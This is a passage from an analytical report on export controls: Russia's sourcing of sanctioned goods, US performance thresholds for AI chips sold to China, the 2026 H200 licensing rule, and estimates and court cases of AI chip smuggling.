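Russia's switch to Chinese goods went furthest where China could make a substitute. By 2023, Chinese goods had replaced nearly all the coalition's sales of static converters, which change the form of an electric current. They did not replace the coalition's processors and some other integrated circuits. Hong Kong took over those sales, and Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) suggest in the second edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that traders may therefore still be sending coalition-made chips through the city.

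Differences between the tiers somewhat support narrow policing. Before the war, Russia bought about $20 million of Tier 1 chips a month through the Netherlands. According to the first edition, Hong Kong's sales hardly make up for the loss of the Dutch supply alone. Russia had much less trouble getting the bearings and optical parts in Tier 3.B, which it found in Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand, and its total imports of these parts probably declined little. Its imports of Tier 4.B machine tools increased.

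Pressure on banks may have reduced India's sales of Tier 3.A goods to Russia. Those sales were $1 million to $10 million in a typical month of 2023, but reached $137 million in August 2024. The American deputy Treasury secretary had reportedly written to India's banking association that July to warn about such transactions, and by September sales had fallen to $7 million. Risinger and colleagues attribute the fall largely to the threat of sanctions. That is plausible, although a few large orders could also explain the spike and the fall, and Russia may have found another seller.

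Shipments of some priority goods to Russia from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan rose in 2025, according to a report covered in bne IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting*.

### Fewer goods at higher prices

Trade values can hide a fall in quantity if prices rise. According to a Bank of Finland study reported by Fortune (2025), the value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose 76 percent from 2021 to 2024, but the quantity fell 13 percent, so the average price doubled. The average price of tapered roller bearings nearly quadrupled.

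The same study found that Chinese prices for export-controlled goods sold to Russia rose by an average of 87 percent over those years, while prices for similar goods sold elsewhere rose by 9 percent (reported in The Moscow Times, *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia*, 2025). After an 87 percent rise, a buyer with a fixed budget would get about 47 percent fewer goods. Turkish sellers charged Russia 25 to 55 percent more for restricted goods than other customers. CEPII attributes the higher prices partly to transport and insurance but mostly to larger profit margins for sellers outside the coalition.

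Other estimates vary widely because they measure different things. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that in 2025 Russia paid China about 300 percent more for priority goods than China's other customers did. But Russia already paid extra in 2021, perhaps because it wanted better products or bought in small quantities. Across all suppliers, its premium over the world price was below 50 percent for most of the war and seems to have shrunk recently. Chupilkin and colleagues, whose data end in 2023, found that the average price of China's dual-use and industrial exports to Russia rose only 10 to 15 percent more than that of unrestricted goods. All these figures are based on average prices within a customs code, so they also rise if Russia switches to, say, better bearings.

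Tiers 1 and 2, the goods officials police most closely, carried the smallest Chinese premiums, while the premium for machine tools in Tier 4.B settled near 300 percent. This does not fit the simplest version of the scarcity argument, in which closer policing leads to higher premiums. The number of alternative sellers may matter more than the intensity of policing. Russia used to buy most of its machine tools from the coalition and now has little choice but China.

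The price of goods moving from Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic into Russia is a closer measure of a smuggler's premium than a Chinese manufacturer's profit margin is. Chupilkin and colleagues found that this price rose about 70 percent, with larger increases for dual-use goods. In the earlier worked example, a premium of 70 on a good costing 100 would make smuggling profitable unless officials caught at least 19 percent of shipments. Part of the real mark-up pays for transport and middlemen, so the actual break-even seizure rate would be lower.

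### What else sets the listed goods apart

Officials chose the priority goods because Russia's weapons makers need them, which distorts the comparison. Demand for these goods grew as Russia expanded weapons production, so imports might have increased without the extra policing. The studies may therefore understate the policing's effect.

Other differences between Tier 1 goods and the rest could make the stricter policing of Tier 1 goods look more effective than it was. Tier 1 goods have few makers by definition, and most of those makers are in coalition countries or use their technology, so a ban would probably have hit these goods hard even if officials had policed everything equally. Russia also seems to have stockpiled. Its monthly imports of Tier 1 goods from the Netherlands jumped to $63 million in December 2021, which raised the baseline for measuring the later fall. Korhonen and Simola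 got similar results when they left out 2020 and 2021, so stockpiling does not explain their main findings.

Agreement among the allies is another possible cause. When Korhonen and Simola excluded EU countries, the remaining coalition members had cut exports of priority goods by about 97 percent relative to unrestricted goods. For other restricted technology, the cut was only 36 percent, compared with 74 percent for the whole coalition. The economists think the allies coordinated closely on the goods most important to the military and less on the rest. This resembles CoCom, whose members accepted controls on weapons but argued about civilian technology. The study used the EU's list, and some of the other countries may never have agreed to restrict everything on it, so their smaller cut is not necessarily defection.

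The growth of the priority list from 38 codes to 50 would allow a better test, which none of these studies carries out. Researchers could compare goods added later, such as bearings for heavy vehicles, with similar restricted goods that stayed off the list, before and after each addition. If extra policing works, Russia's total imports of the added goods from all suppliers should fall relative to the others.

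### Cheap parts and AI servers

Russia may be able to keep building missiles even if imports fall sharply, because each missile needs only a limited number of foreign parts and the army can take those parts before civilian factories do. According to the summary of KSE Institute's *How Russia Continues To Import Components For Its Military Production*, researchers examined almost 2,800 foreign components from Russian equipment that Ukraine had captured or destroyed. About 72 percent originated in the United States, according to Gerut (2026), *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*.

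The chips in these weapons are often ordinary commercial products. Companies sell nearly a trillion chips worldwide each year, and AI processors are a small percentage of them. The rest are mostly inexpensive parts that also go into cars, medical devices and consumer electronics. Congress acknowledged in a 2018 law that controls one country imposes alone on widely available goods are generally less effective.

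AI servers are much scarcer and more expensive than microcontrollers. Gerut describes an alleged attempt in 2023 to buy 750 servers for $170 million, or about $227,000 each, and divert them to China. Most of the servers contained controlled Nvidia chips. At a hypothetical $2 per microcontroller, a smuggler would have to move more than 110,000 of them to match the value of one server. But a large order for servers can attract attention, and one company's compliance checks stopped the alleged purchase.

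A server is also easier to track after the sale than a microcontroller. It has a large, identifiable chassis, and its owner may want repairs or software support, though Nvidia says it provides neither for diverted systems. A microcontroller can pass through several distributors and end up on a circuit board that nobody outside Russia sees until the missile containing it lands. Closely policing a short list should therefore work better for AI servers than it has for weapons parts, provided that officials check where the servers go.

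## Performance limits on chips sold to China

After the United States limited the performance of AI chips sold to China in 2022, Nvidia repeatedly designed new chips that fell just below the limits. In January 2026, the US government created a legal way for Chinese buyers to get the H200, a chip far above the old limits.

### The 2022 limit and the A800

Under the October 2022 limit, a chip needed a licence only if it both had computing power of at least 4,800 on the scale that BIS now calls TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Connection speed matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips spend part of their time waiting for one another's results.

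Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) gives its peak rate as 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 624 × 8, or 4,992. Its link to other Nvidia chips carries 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia needed to lower only the TPP or the link speed, so it left the computing power alone, slowed the link to 400 and sold the result in China as the A800. It turned the newer H100 into the H800 in the same way, cutting the link from 900 to 400.

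The H800 therefore needed no licence, although it computed as fast as the H100. The slower link between chips hampered very large training runs but made little difference to a model that fitted on one or two chips.

### Performance density and the H20

In October 2023 BIS stopped using connection speed as a criterion, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) reports that the agency described its changes as closing loopholes. By then Chinese companies had been able to buy the redesigned chips for about a year. If BIS had limited computing power alone from the start, the rule would have covered more items and Nvidia could not have sold those chips to China.

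A limit on TPP alone has its own gap, because a customer can buy several small chips in place of one big one. BIS therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres

Performance density is a chip's computing power divided by its area, counting only silicon made with advanced manufacturing methods. A small, powerful chip therefore has a high density. To lower the density without reducing computing power, a designer must use more of this silicon, which makes each unit of computing more expensive.

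For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the 2023 rule set these limits:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Top | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Exporters needed a licence to send top-tier chips to China, and BIS would presumably refuse it. They could send lower-tier chips after notifying BIS, if the agency did not object.

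Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell outside both tiers. It does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368, which is 32 below the lower tier's threshold for a chip of its density. Its die is about 814 square millimetres, the same as the H100's, so its density is 2.9, also below the 3.2 limit. If Nvidia had put the same computing power on 400 square millimetres, the density would have been 5.92 and the chip would have been in the top tier.

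| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | How it stood under the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Legal until the 2023 rule |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Controlled from 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | Legal until the 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Legal until April 2025, then by licence |
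| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

The H20 has the full link speed of the H100, because the new rule no longer limited link speed. It also has more memory, 96 gigabytes against the H100's usual 80, and reads it faster, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,350. Memory speed is important for running a finished model because the chip has to read the model's weights each time it produces a word or part of a word. An H20 could read a 70-gigabyte model about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so the H20 can answer a single user slightly faster even though it has only 15 percent of the H100's computing power. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once, because one reading of the weights then serves all of them and computing power becomes the limit.

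BIS set a looser limit for chips made for other markets, such as gaming, restricting them only if their TPP was 4,800 or more. Gupta and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card had a TPP of about 5,285. Nvidia made a version for China, the 4090D, with about 11 percent fewer active processing cores, which lowers its TPP to roughly 4,700. Gaming cards are less useful for training because they cannot pass data directly to one another, but Nvidia imposes that restriction through software. Gupta and colleagues report that Tiny Corp., an AI hardware startup, published a modified driver in 2024 that removed the restriction from the 4090.

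### The H20 licence of 2025

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The government left the published thresholds unchanged but extended the requirement to other chips that matched the H20's memory or connection speed, neither of which the 2023 limits had restricted. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders it could no longer use.

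The government reversed course that summer. Nvidia announced in July that officials had promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. But by then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

Nvidia had meanwhile designed another product below the limits, the RTX 6000D. According to The Indian Express's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, major Chinese technology companies showed little interest at first because they thought it was too expensive for what it could do and hoped the US government would eventually allow something better.

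### Conditions for selling the H200

President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200, which has the same computing power as the H100 but more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS seems to have set these limits to fit existing chips. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X, and the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit.

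An exporter that wants case-by-case review must meet several conditions.

Exports of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of what the exporter has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers since launch, it could send 500,000 to China. The rule's introduction counts products, while the regulation adds up their total processing performance (TPP), but both methods give the same limit for a single model. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need.

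The cap on each chip is half its American sales, so it rises with those sales and sets no fixed ceiling on China's computing power. Redesigning a chip for China is pointless under this policy, because a chip built only for China has no American sales, so its cap is zero.

Before chips are exported to China, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must check every shipment in the United States, though it may test only a sample from each batch. The laboratory confirms the chips' computing power, memory and connection speed, which makes it hard to pass off a faster chip as an H200. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and BIS still presumes it will deny licenses for chips shipped to China directly from abroad. The chips therefore have to pass through the United States, where they incur a 25 percent import tariff, as *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*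 (2026) explains.

**Customer checks.** The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons-related use and describe the buyer's physical security. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent prohibited organisations from using the chips remotely. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote customers from China and seven other places. Unless BIS agrees otherwise, the buyer's cloud customers may share models trained on the chips only with parties named in the application.

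BIS expected only about 100 more applications a year, so officials could examine each one closely, as advocates of narrow controls would hope. But the laboratory test doesn't show what happens after delivery. BIS then depends heavily on reports from exporters and buyers, as it did with computers for Russia in the 1990s.

The rule is oddly narrow in the destinations it covers. A Chinese company can seek case-by-case approval for H200s in Shanghai, but BIS presumes denial if the same company wants them for a data centre in Malaysia.

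### Few H200s reach the mainland

Washington approved chip sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Each company was thought to be allowed up to 100,000 chips, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). If all 10 had bought that many, China would have gained a million H100-equivalents, measured by total processing performance (TPP).

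Chinese officials did not want companies to depend on American technology, so they issued import permits case by case and kept out most of the licensed H200 chips. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that the first deliveries came in August 2026 and that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

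About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by November, according to two unnamed people cited in a Reuters report that CNA published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. One source for the report said several major internet companies had each received about 10,000. The mainland therefore probably had tens of thousands, plus an unknown but apparently small number that arrived through intermediaries.

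The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, a total that covers all licensed chips of the H200's generation, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 80,000 chips would cost $2.4 billion and 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may have sold some of the chips earlier or not yet counted the revenue, or the sources may have been wrong.

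On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed H200 chips to China and that its forecast included no further sales of them there. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

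Beijing's import restrictions make evasion harder to count. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. An approved buyer that smuggles its own H200s from Hong Kong to Shenzhen may therefore be evading only Chinese controls, depending on the terms of its licence. If it resells them to a company that Washington has not approved, it is probably breaking American rules too.

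### Did legal chips reduce smuggling?

In theory, a legal substitute reduces smuggling by lowering what buyers will pay for the banned chip. The H20 was a poor substitute in computing power because an H100 had nearly seven times its total processing performance (TPP). The H200 is much closer to the best chips. Nvidia's B200, a newer Blackwell chip that the United States still bars from China, has a TPP of about 36,000, which is 2.3 times the H200's. Plentiful H200s should therefore have reduced the incentive to smuggle by more than H20s did, while giving China nearly seven times as much computing power per chip as the H20.

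The H200s were always scarce in China. One person told Reuters that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s. That was about three times the price a year earlier, before Washington legalised the sales. Blackwell servers cost more than 20 million yuan. These prices show that an American licence does little to ease a shortage when Beijing blocks the imports, so they are a poor test of whether legal chips displace smuggled ones.

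A proper test would need three sets of monthly figures:

- the price of banned chips in China compared with their price elsewhere;
- the number of legal chips delivered;
- an estimate of smuggled chips that does not depend on how hard officials were looking.

Researchers could then look at how prices moved when the legal supply changed. If legal substitutes reduce smuggling, the premium that Chinese buyers pay for banned chips over prices elsewhere should have risen after the H20 licence requirement of April 2025 and fallen when legal deliveries increased. The premium is a better measure than the Chinese price alone because a worldwide AI boom also raises chip prices.

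Only some of the data on chip sales and smuggling is public. Nvidia publishes quarterly revenue, which gives a rough idea of legal sales, but BIS keeps individual licence records confidential. Press reports of black-market prices rely on anonymous traders and buyers, and often cite only one price. Estimates of the number of smuggled chips are very uncertain.

There is some evidence that Chinese developers continued to use the best chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. Even if the study is right, the developers could have rented those chips abroad, which was often legal at the time. The finding also does not show whether they would have used more Blackwell chips without legal access to older ones.

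Orders for Nvidia's weaker chips suggest that buyers treat different chips as substitutes. Companies that turned down the RTX 6000D in 2025 rushed to order a similar chip, the RTX PRO 5500, in 2026, after losing hope that Washington would allow much better ones. If they also treat legal chips as substitutes for smuggled ones, a larger legal supply would reduce smuggling, but this is an inference from their legal orders.

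### Chips below the limit as a way round the control

Gupta and colleagues argue that the limit fails because better software makes up for the weaker chips it allows. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent released in November 2024 and said it had trained on H20s. Tencent used a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. It also did many calculations with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, and used Microsoft software to divide the model efficiently among many chips.

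The researchers checked Tencent's account against its published training code. The code uses a communications library that works only with Nvidia chips, a number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100 generation, and a way of sharing memory that Nvidia reserves for data-centre chips. These features fit the H20, A100 and H100, so the code alone doesn't show which chip Tencent used. Tencent had a motive to name a legal chip, but it had named the A100 in the documentation for another model that year, which makes a cover-up seem less likely.

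*Whack-a-Chip* overstates how close the H20 is to the H100, at least in computing power. It puts the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, but the H20's total processing performance (TPP) is 15 percent of the H100's. To match the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a developer would need about 67,000 H20s, along with the buildings and electricity to run them.

The opposing view is that the gap in the quality and quantity of chips still holds China back. Efficient software also runs on better chips, so if a new technique doubles what every chip can do, a laboratory with H100s keeps its lead over one with the same number of H20s. Gupta and colleagues called Hunyuan-Large state of the art, but they compared it with other open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, and not with the best private American models. Their evidence shows that a company could train a good model on H20s in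 2024, but not that it could keep up with the leaders.

The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a stronger example in December 2024, when it reported that it had trained its V3 model, which rivalled leading American ones, on 2,048 H800s, using special code to cope with the slow links. But the H800 had the full computing power of the H100, so V3 is better evidence of the weakness of the 2022 limit than of the 2023 one. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier that year that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

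By 2026 the shortage was easier to see. The Indian Express reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards at about $11,400 each. Nvidia told its partners they might receive only 5 to 10 percent of what they had requested. The companies wanted the cards mainly to run models, which usually takes less computing power than training them. The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026) reports that Beijing had asked companies for their purchasing plans, so it might permit these imports while holding back the H200.

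The asking price for a black-market H200 server is about $112,000 per chip, nearly ten times the price of an RTX PRO 5500. That figure includes the rest of the server, which may not have sold at that price, but a difference this large suggests that buyers do not think software makes the two chips interchangeable. After BIS tightened the rules again in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the change "sets everyone back in China". The orders and prices support his claim, though Chinese executives may exaggerate the harm to win looser rules, just as American chipmakers may exaggerate the futility of controls that reduce their sales.

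Which view is right depends partly on what the United States wanted the control to achieve. If the aim was to stop China from training capable models at all, the control had failed by the end of 2024. The evidence from 2026 suggests it was working as a way to keep China's computing power below that of the United States, with help from China's own import restrictions.

Lower performance limits would have kept the H20 out of China, but they would also have made more kinds of chip worth smuggling. Gupta and colleagues expected Chinese companies to respond by stockpiling, smuggling and renting chips, as they had before, and expected Huawei's chips to improve. Buyers could also link larger numbers of weaker chips, as they did with computers in the 1990s. The H200 rule addresses this by capping the total quantity, but the cap does not apply to chips weak enough to need no licence, such as the millions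 of RTX PRO 5500s that Chinese companies have tried to order.

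## Chip smuggling to China

Chinese companies that cannot buy the best AI chips legally can buy smuggled ones. Smuggling has probably been heavy, even though the American controls cover few items. Nobody knows the total to within a factor of five.

### How many chips?

Researchers estimate chip smuggling to China by starting with the smuggling that reporters and prosecutors have found and guessing how much they missed, because no one counts smuggled chips as they cross the border.

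*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a CNAS working paper by Grunewald and Fist (2025), estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Grunewald and Fist modelled two routes. On one, sellers in China obtain small lots through shell companies, and the total is the number of sellers multiplied by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers advertising online, and Grunewald and Fist found a similar number, so they used a range of 38 to 150 sellers. They assumed that each seller sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month.

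The estimate depends most on sales per seller, because the highest value for that figure is almost 60 times the lowest. The lowest, about 200 chips a year, is roughly the average that press reports imply. If 70 sellers each sold 200 chips, the total would be 14,000. The median estimate of 140,000 therefore requires some sellers to handle far more, which is plausible because reporters had heard of single orders for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips.

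On the other route, cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy chips in bulk and send some of them on to China. Grunewald and Fist assumed that one to ten such companies each bought 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverted 40 to 99 percent of them. They put a 75 percent chance on only the shell-company route mattering in 2024, a 20 percent chance on both routes mattering, and a 5 percent chance on their whole approach being wrong. They may have given bulk buyers too little weight, since American prosecutors later accused a single company of buying, over two years, servers that held roughly 80,000 chips.

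As a check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per chip listing, which implies roughly 98,000 chips across all the listings. But only one of the sites had stock figures, and some listings were probably fake, so the search is better evidence that a market exists than of its size.

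*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines two methods and estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's AI computing power.

The first method counts alleged cases. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equal in computing power to about 282,000 H100s. Almost 90 percent of that power comes from two cases, the Supermicro prosecution and the allegations against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then divided it by the share of smuggling it thinks is detected. If 150,000 H100-equivalents remained after the reductions, for example, a detection rate of 80 percent would imply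 a true total of about 190,000, and 10 percent would imply 1.5 million.

Nobody has measured that rate for chips. Epoch AI bases its median estimate of 25 percent on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the range as 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note. This method gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The other method estimates the total from the resale market inside China. Epoch AI took Grunewald and Fist's ranges for the number of sellers and their sales, widened the range for the number of sellers in 2025, and allowed for some very large dealers during the months when Nvidia could not sell the H20. It then added chips that buyers obtained in other ways, assuming that these dealers handled about 82 percent of the trade. The median estimate is 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

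The medians are close, but the ranges are so wide that they would probably overlap even if one method were badly wrong. Epoch AI's result does not independently confirm Grunewald and Fist's, because the resale method reuses their figures. Aqib Zakaria of the publication ChinaTalk also started from their estimate for 2024 when he calculated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

The final range may also be too narrow. Epoch AI averaged simulated results from its two methods, which raised the bottom of the range to 290,000, higher than the bottom of either method's own range. Averaging reduces uncertainty when errors tend to cancel out, but both methods rely partly on the same press investigations, so they may err in the same direction.

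In November 2026, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis estimated a much larger total of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware that had reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. SemiAnalysis did not say how many chips this was or which models they were. Tom's Hardware divided 1.5 gigawatts by the power rating of a single chip to get about 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million of the newer B200s.

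That conversion assumes that the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the chips. If it also covers the rest of the servers and the cooling, and these double the power needed per chip, both counts fall by half. The total could therefore range from about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, if all the chips were H200s and the figure includes servers and cooling, to 3.4 million, if all were B200s and it covers chips alone. The lower part of this range overlaps with Epoch AI's, and SemiAnalysis could include almost another year of smuggling. Still, SemiAnalysis's number deserves less weight until the firm explains how it calculated it.

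| Source | Period | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Zakaria | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | To late 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts | None reported |

None of these figures shows how much of China's demand for chips smuggling met. Epoch AI says its median estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, which puts the world total at about 22 million H100-equivalents. If Chinese companies would have bought a fifth of that total without controls, smuggling supplied about 15 percent of what they would have bought. The controls could therefore have stopped most purchases even though smugglers supplied a large part of China's AI computing power.

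### What prosecutors have proved

The largest case began on 17 March 2026, when prosecutors filed an indictment in Manhattan. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) gives the docket number as 1:26-cr-00100. The indictment charges Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to send servers to China without a licence. The other defendants are Steven Chang, a manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a broker.

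In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as if for its own use, and that a shipping firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors give a specific figure for diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million of servers went to China, though some reports treat the whole $2.5 billion as diverted. The indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, also alleges that "most of the servers" the company ordered for the defendants ended up in China.

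The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to break the export rules and to obstruct justice. His plea does not prove the charges against the others. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Liaw pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on 2 November 2026, and that Chang was a fugitive. Supermicro is not a defendant and denies knowing about the scheme. Alibaba denies receiving the servers.

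The alleged scheme exploited a control that was narrow by destination. The buyer was reportedly in Thailand, one of five countries for which BIS began requiring licences only in November 2026. Before then, no official had to approve the orders, and the main obstacle was Supermicro's own check that the buyer intended to use the servers. A broader rule would have required BIS to review the orders. That might not have stopped them, since Japanese and Norwegian officials approved the Toshiba exports based on false papers. But prosecutors say the Thai buyer could neither store nor use so many servers, which a licensing officer might have noticed.

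The Texas case is smaller, but more of it is settled. Alan Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025, and a court unsealed records of the case that December. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025.

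Much less than that seems to have reached China. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports the US attorney's statement that investigators kept about $100 million of chips from leaving. If those chips were part of the $160 million, about $60 million worth got out. Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, estimates that 1,776 H100s reached China. Together, these figures imply a plausible price of about $34,000 per chip, so the two accounts are consistent.

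Hsu bought his chips from a supplier in North Carolina and described them on shipping papers as adapters and other computer equipment. The same investigation led to charges, still unproven, against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Prosecutors say Gong's workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

Requiring licences for more countries would not have stopped Hsu. He bought the chips inside the United States, where the sale needed no export licence, and then lied about what he was shipping. Fisman and Wei found the same kind of false classification in Chinese tariff records. It works because so much ordinary computer equipment can legally go to China. BIS could make false classification less useful by restricting ordinary parts too, but that would burden a vast trade.

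In Taiwan, prosecutors accuse nine people with links to Nvidia, Supermicro and three other firms of arranging to export 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, another Blackwell chip. They say 74 of the servers reached China. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, which would make 592 chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the accused allegedly used shell companies and forged papers naming Japan as the destination. Officials came across the scheme while investigating drug smuggling. The case was still before the courts in November 2026.

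The Taiwanese charges also suggest that an important partner is willing to enforce the control. Singapore arrested three people in early 2025 for allegedly misrepresenting the destination of servers worth $390 million. Both cases fit the argument that allies enforce a short list more readily, though prosecutions alone do not show how much smuggling either government misses.

### How much extra do buyers pay?

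The case for narrow controls depends heavily on how much more smuggled chips cost than legal ones. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. Epoch AI says resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

Some of this disagreement comes from uncertainty about the legal price. Epoch AI's figures for three large orders that reporters uncovered in 2024 give these prices per chip:

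| Order | Resale price | Legal price | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 chips | $51,500 | $25,000 | 106% |
| 4,800 chips | $47,900 | $37,500 | 28% |
| 2,400 chips | $50,000 | Not given | Unknown |

Buyers paid about $50,000 per chip in all three cases. The premium for one order looks nearly four times as large as the premium for another, mainly because the legal prices differ. One legal price may be for chips alone and the other for complete servers.

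In the earlier worked example, smuggling at a premium of 28 is profitable unless officials catch about 9 percent of shipments, and at a premium of 106 they would have to catch about 26 percent. Epoch AI's median guess is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, which in the example would make smuggling barely profitable even at the larger premium. But smugglers' expected losses are probably much smaller than in the example, because investigators often learn of a shipment after the buyer has paid, and many smugglers live beyond the reach of American courts.

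A low premium can also mean that enforcement is weak. When smuggling is cheap and safe, competition among smugglers keeps the price in China not far above the price elsewhere. Better policing should make chips scarcer and raise the premium, at least at first. A government therefore cannot tell from the premium alone whether demand is weak or smuggling is easy.

There is little evidence on how premiums moved when the rules changed, but there is more on quantities. Reports from 2023 mostly described sales of tens of chips, while those from 2024 described hundreds or thousands. The increase came after the October 2023 rule ended legal sales of the A800 and H800, which fits the prediction that removing a legal substitute encourages smuggling. But the H100 also became more plentiful over this period, and demand for AI chips was growing everywhere.

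The H20 licence requirement of April 2025 is another test. The Financial Times found that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of chips into China between then and July, which Epoch AI estimates at about 24,000 chips. That is around 8,000 a month, compared with nearly 12,000 a month in Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for the previous year. The comparison does not show that smuggling fell, because the newspaper counted only what it could trace. Smugglers were also getting Blackwell chips that spring, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the H20 rule. Epoch AI reports that demand for smuggled chips seemed to drop after the United States reversed the requirement in July, but it could not tell whether demand recovered when China blocked the H20.

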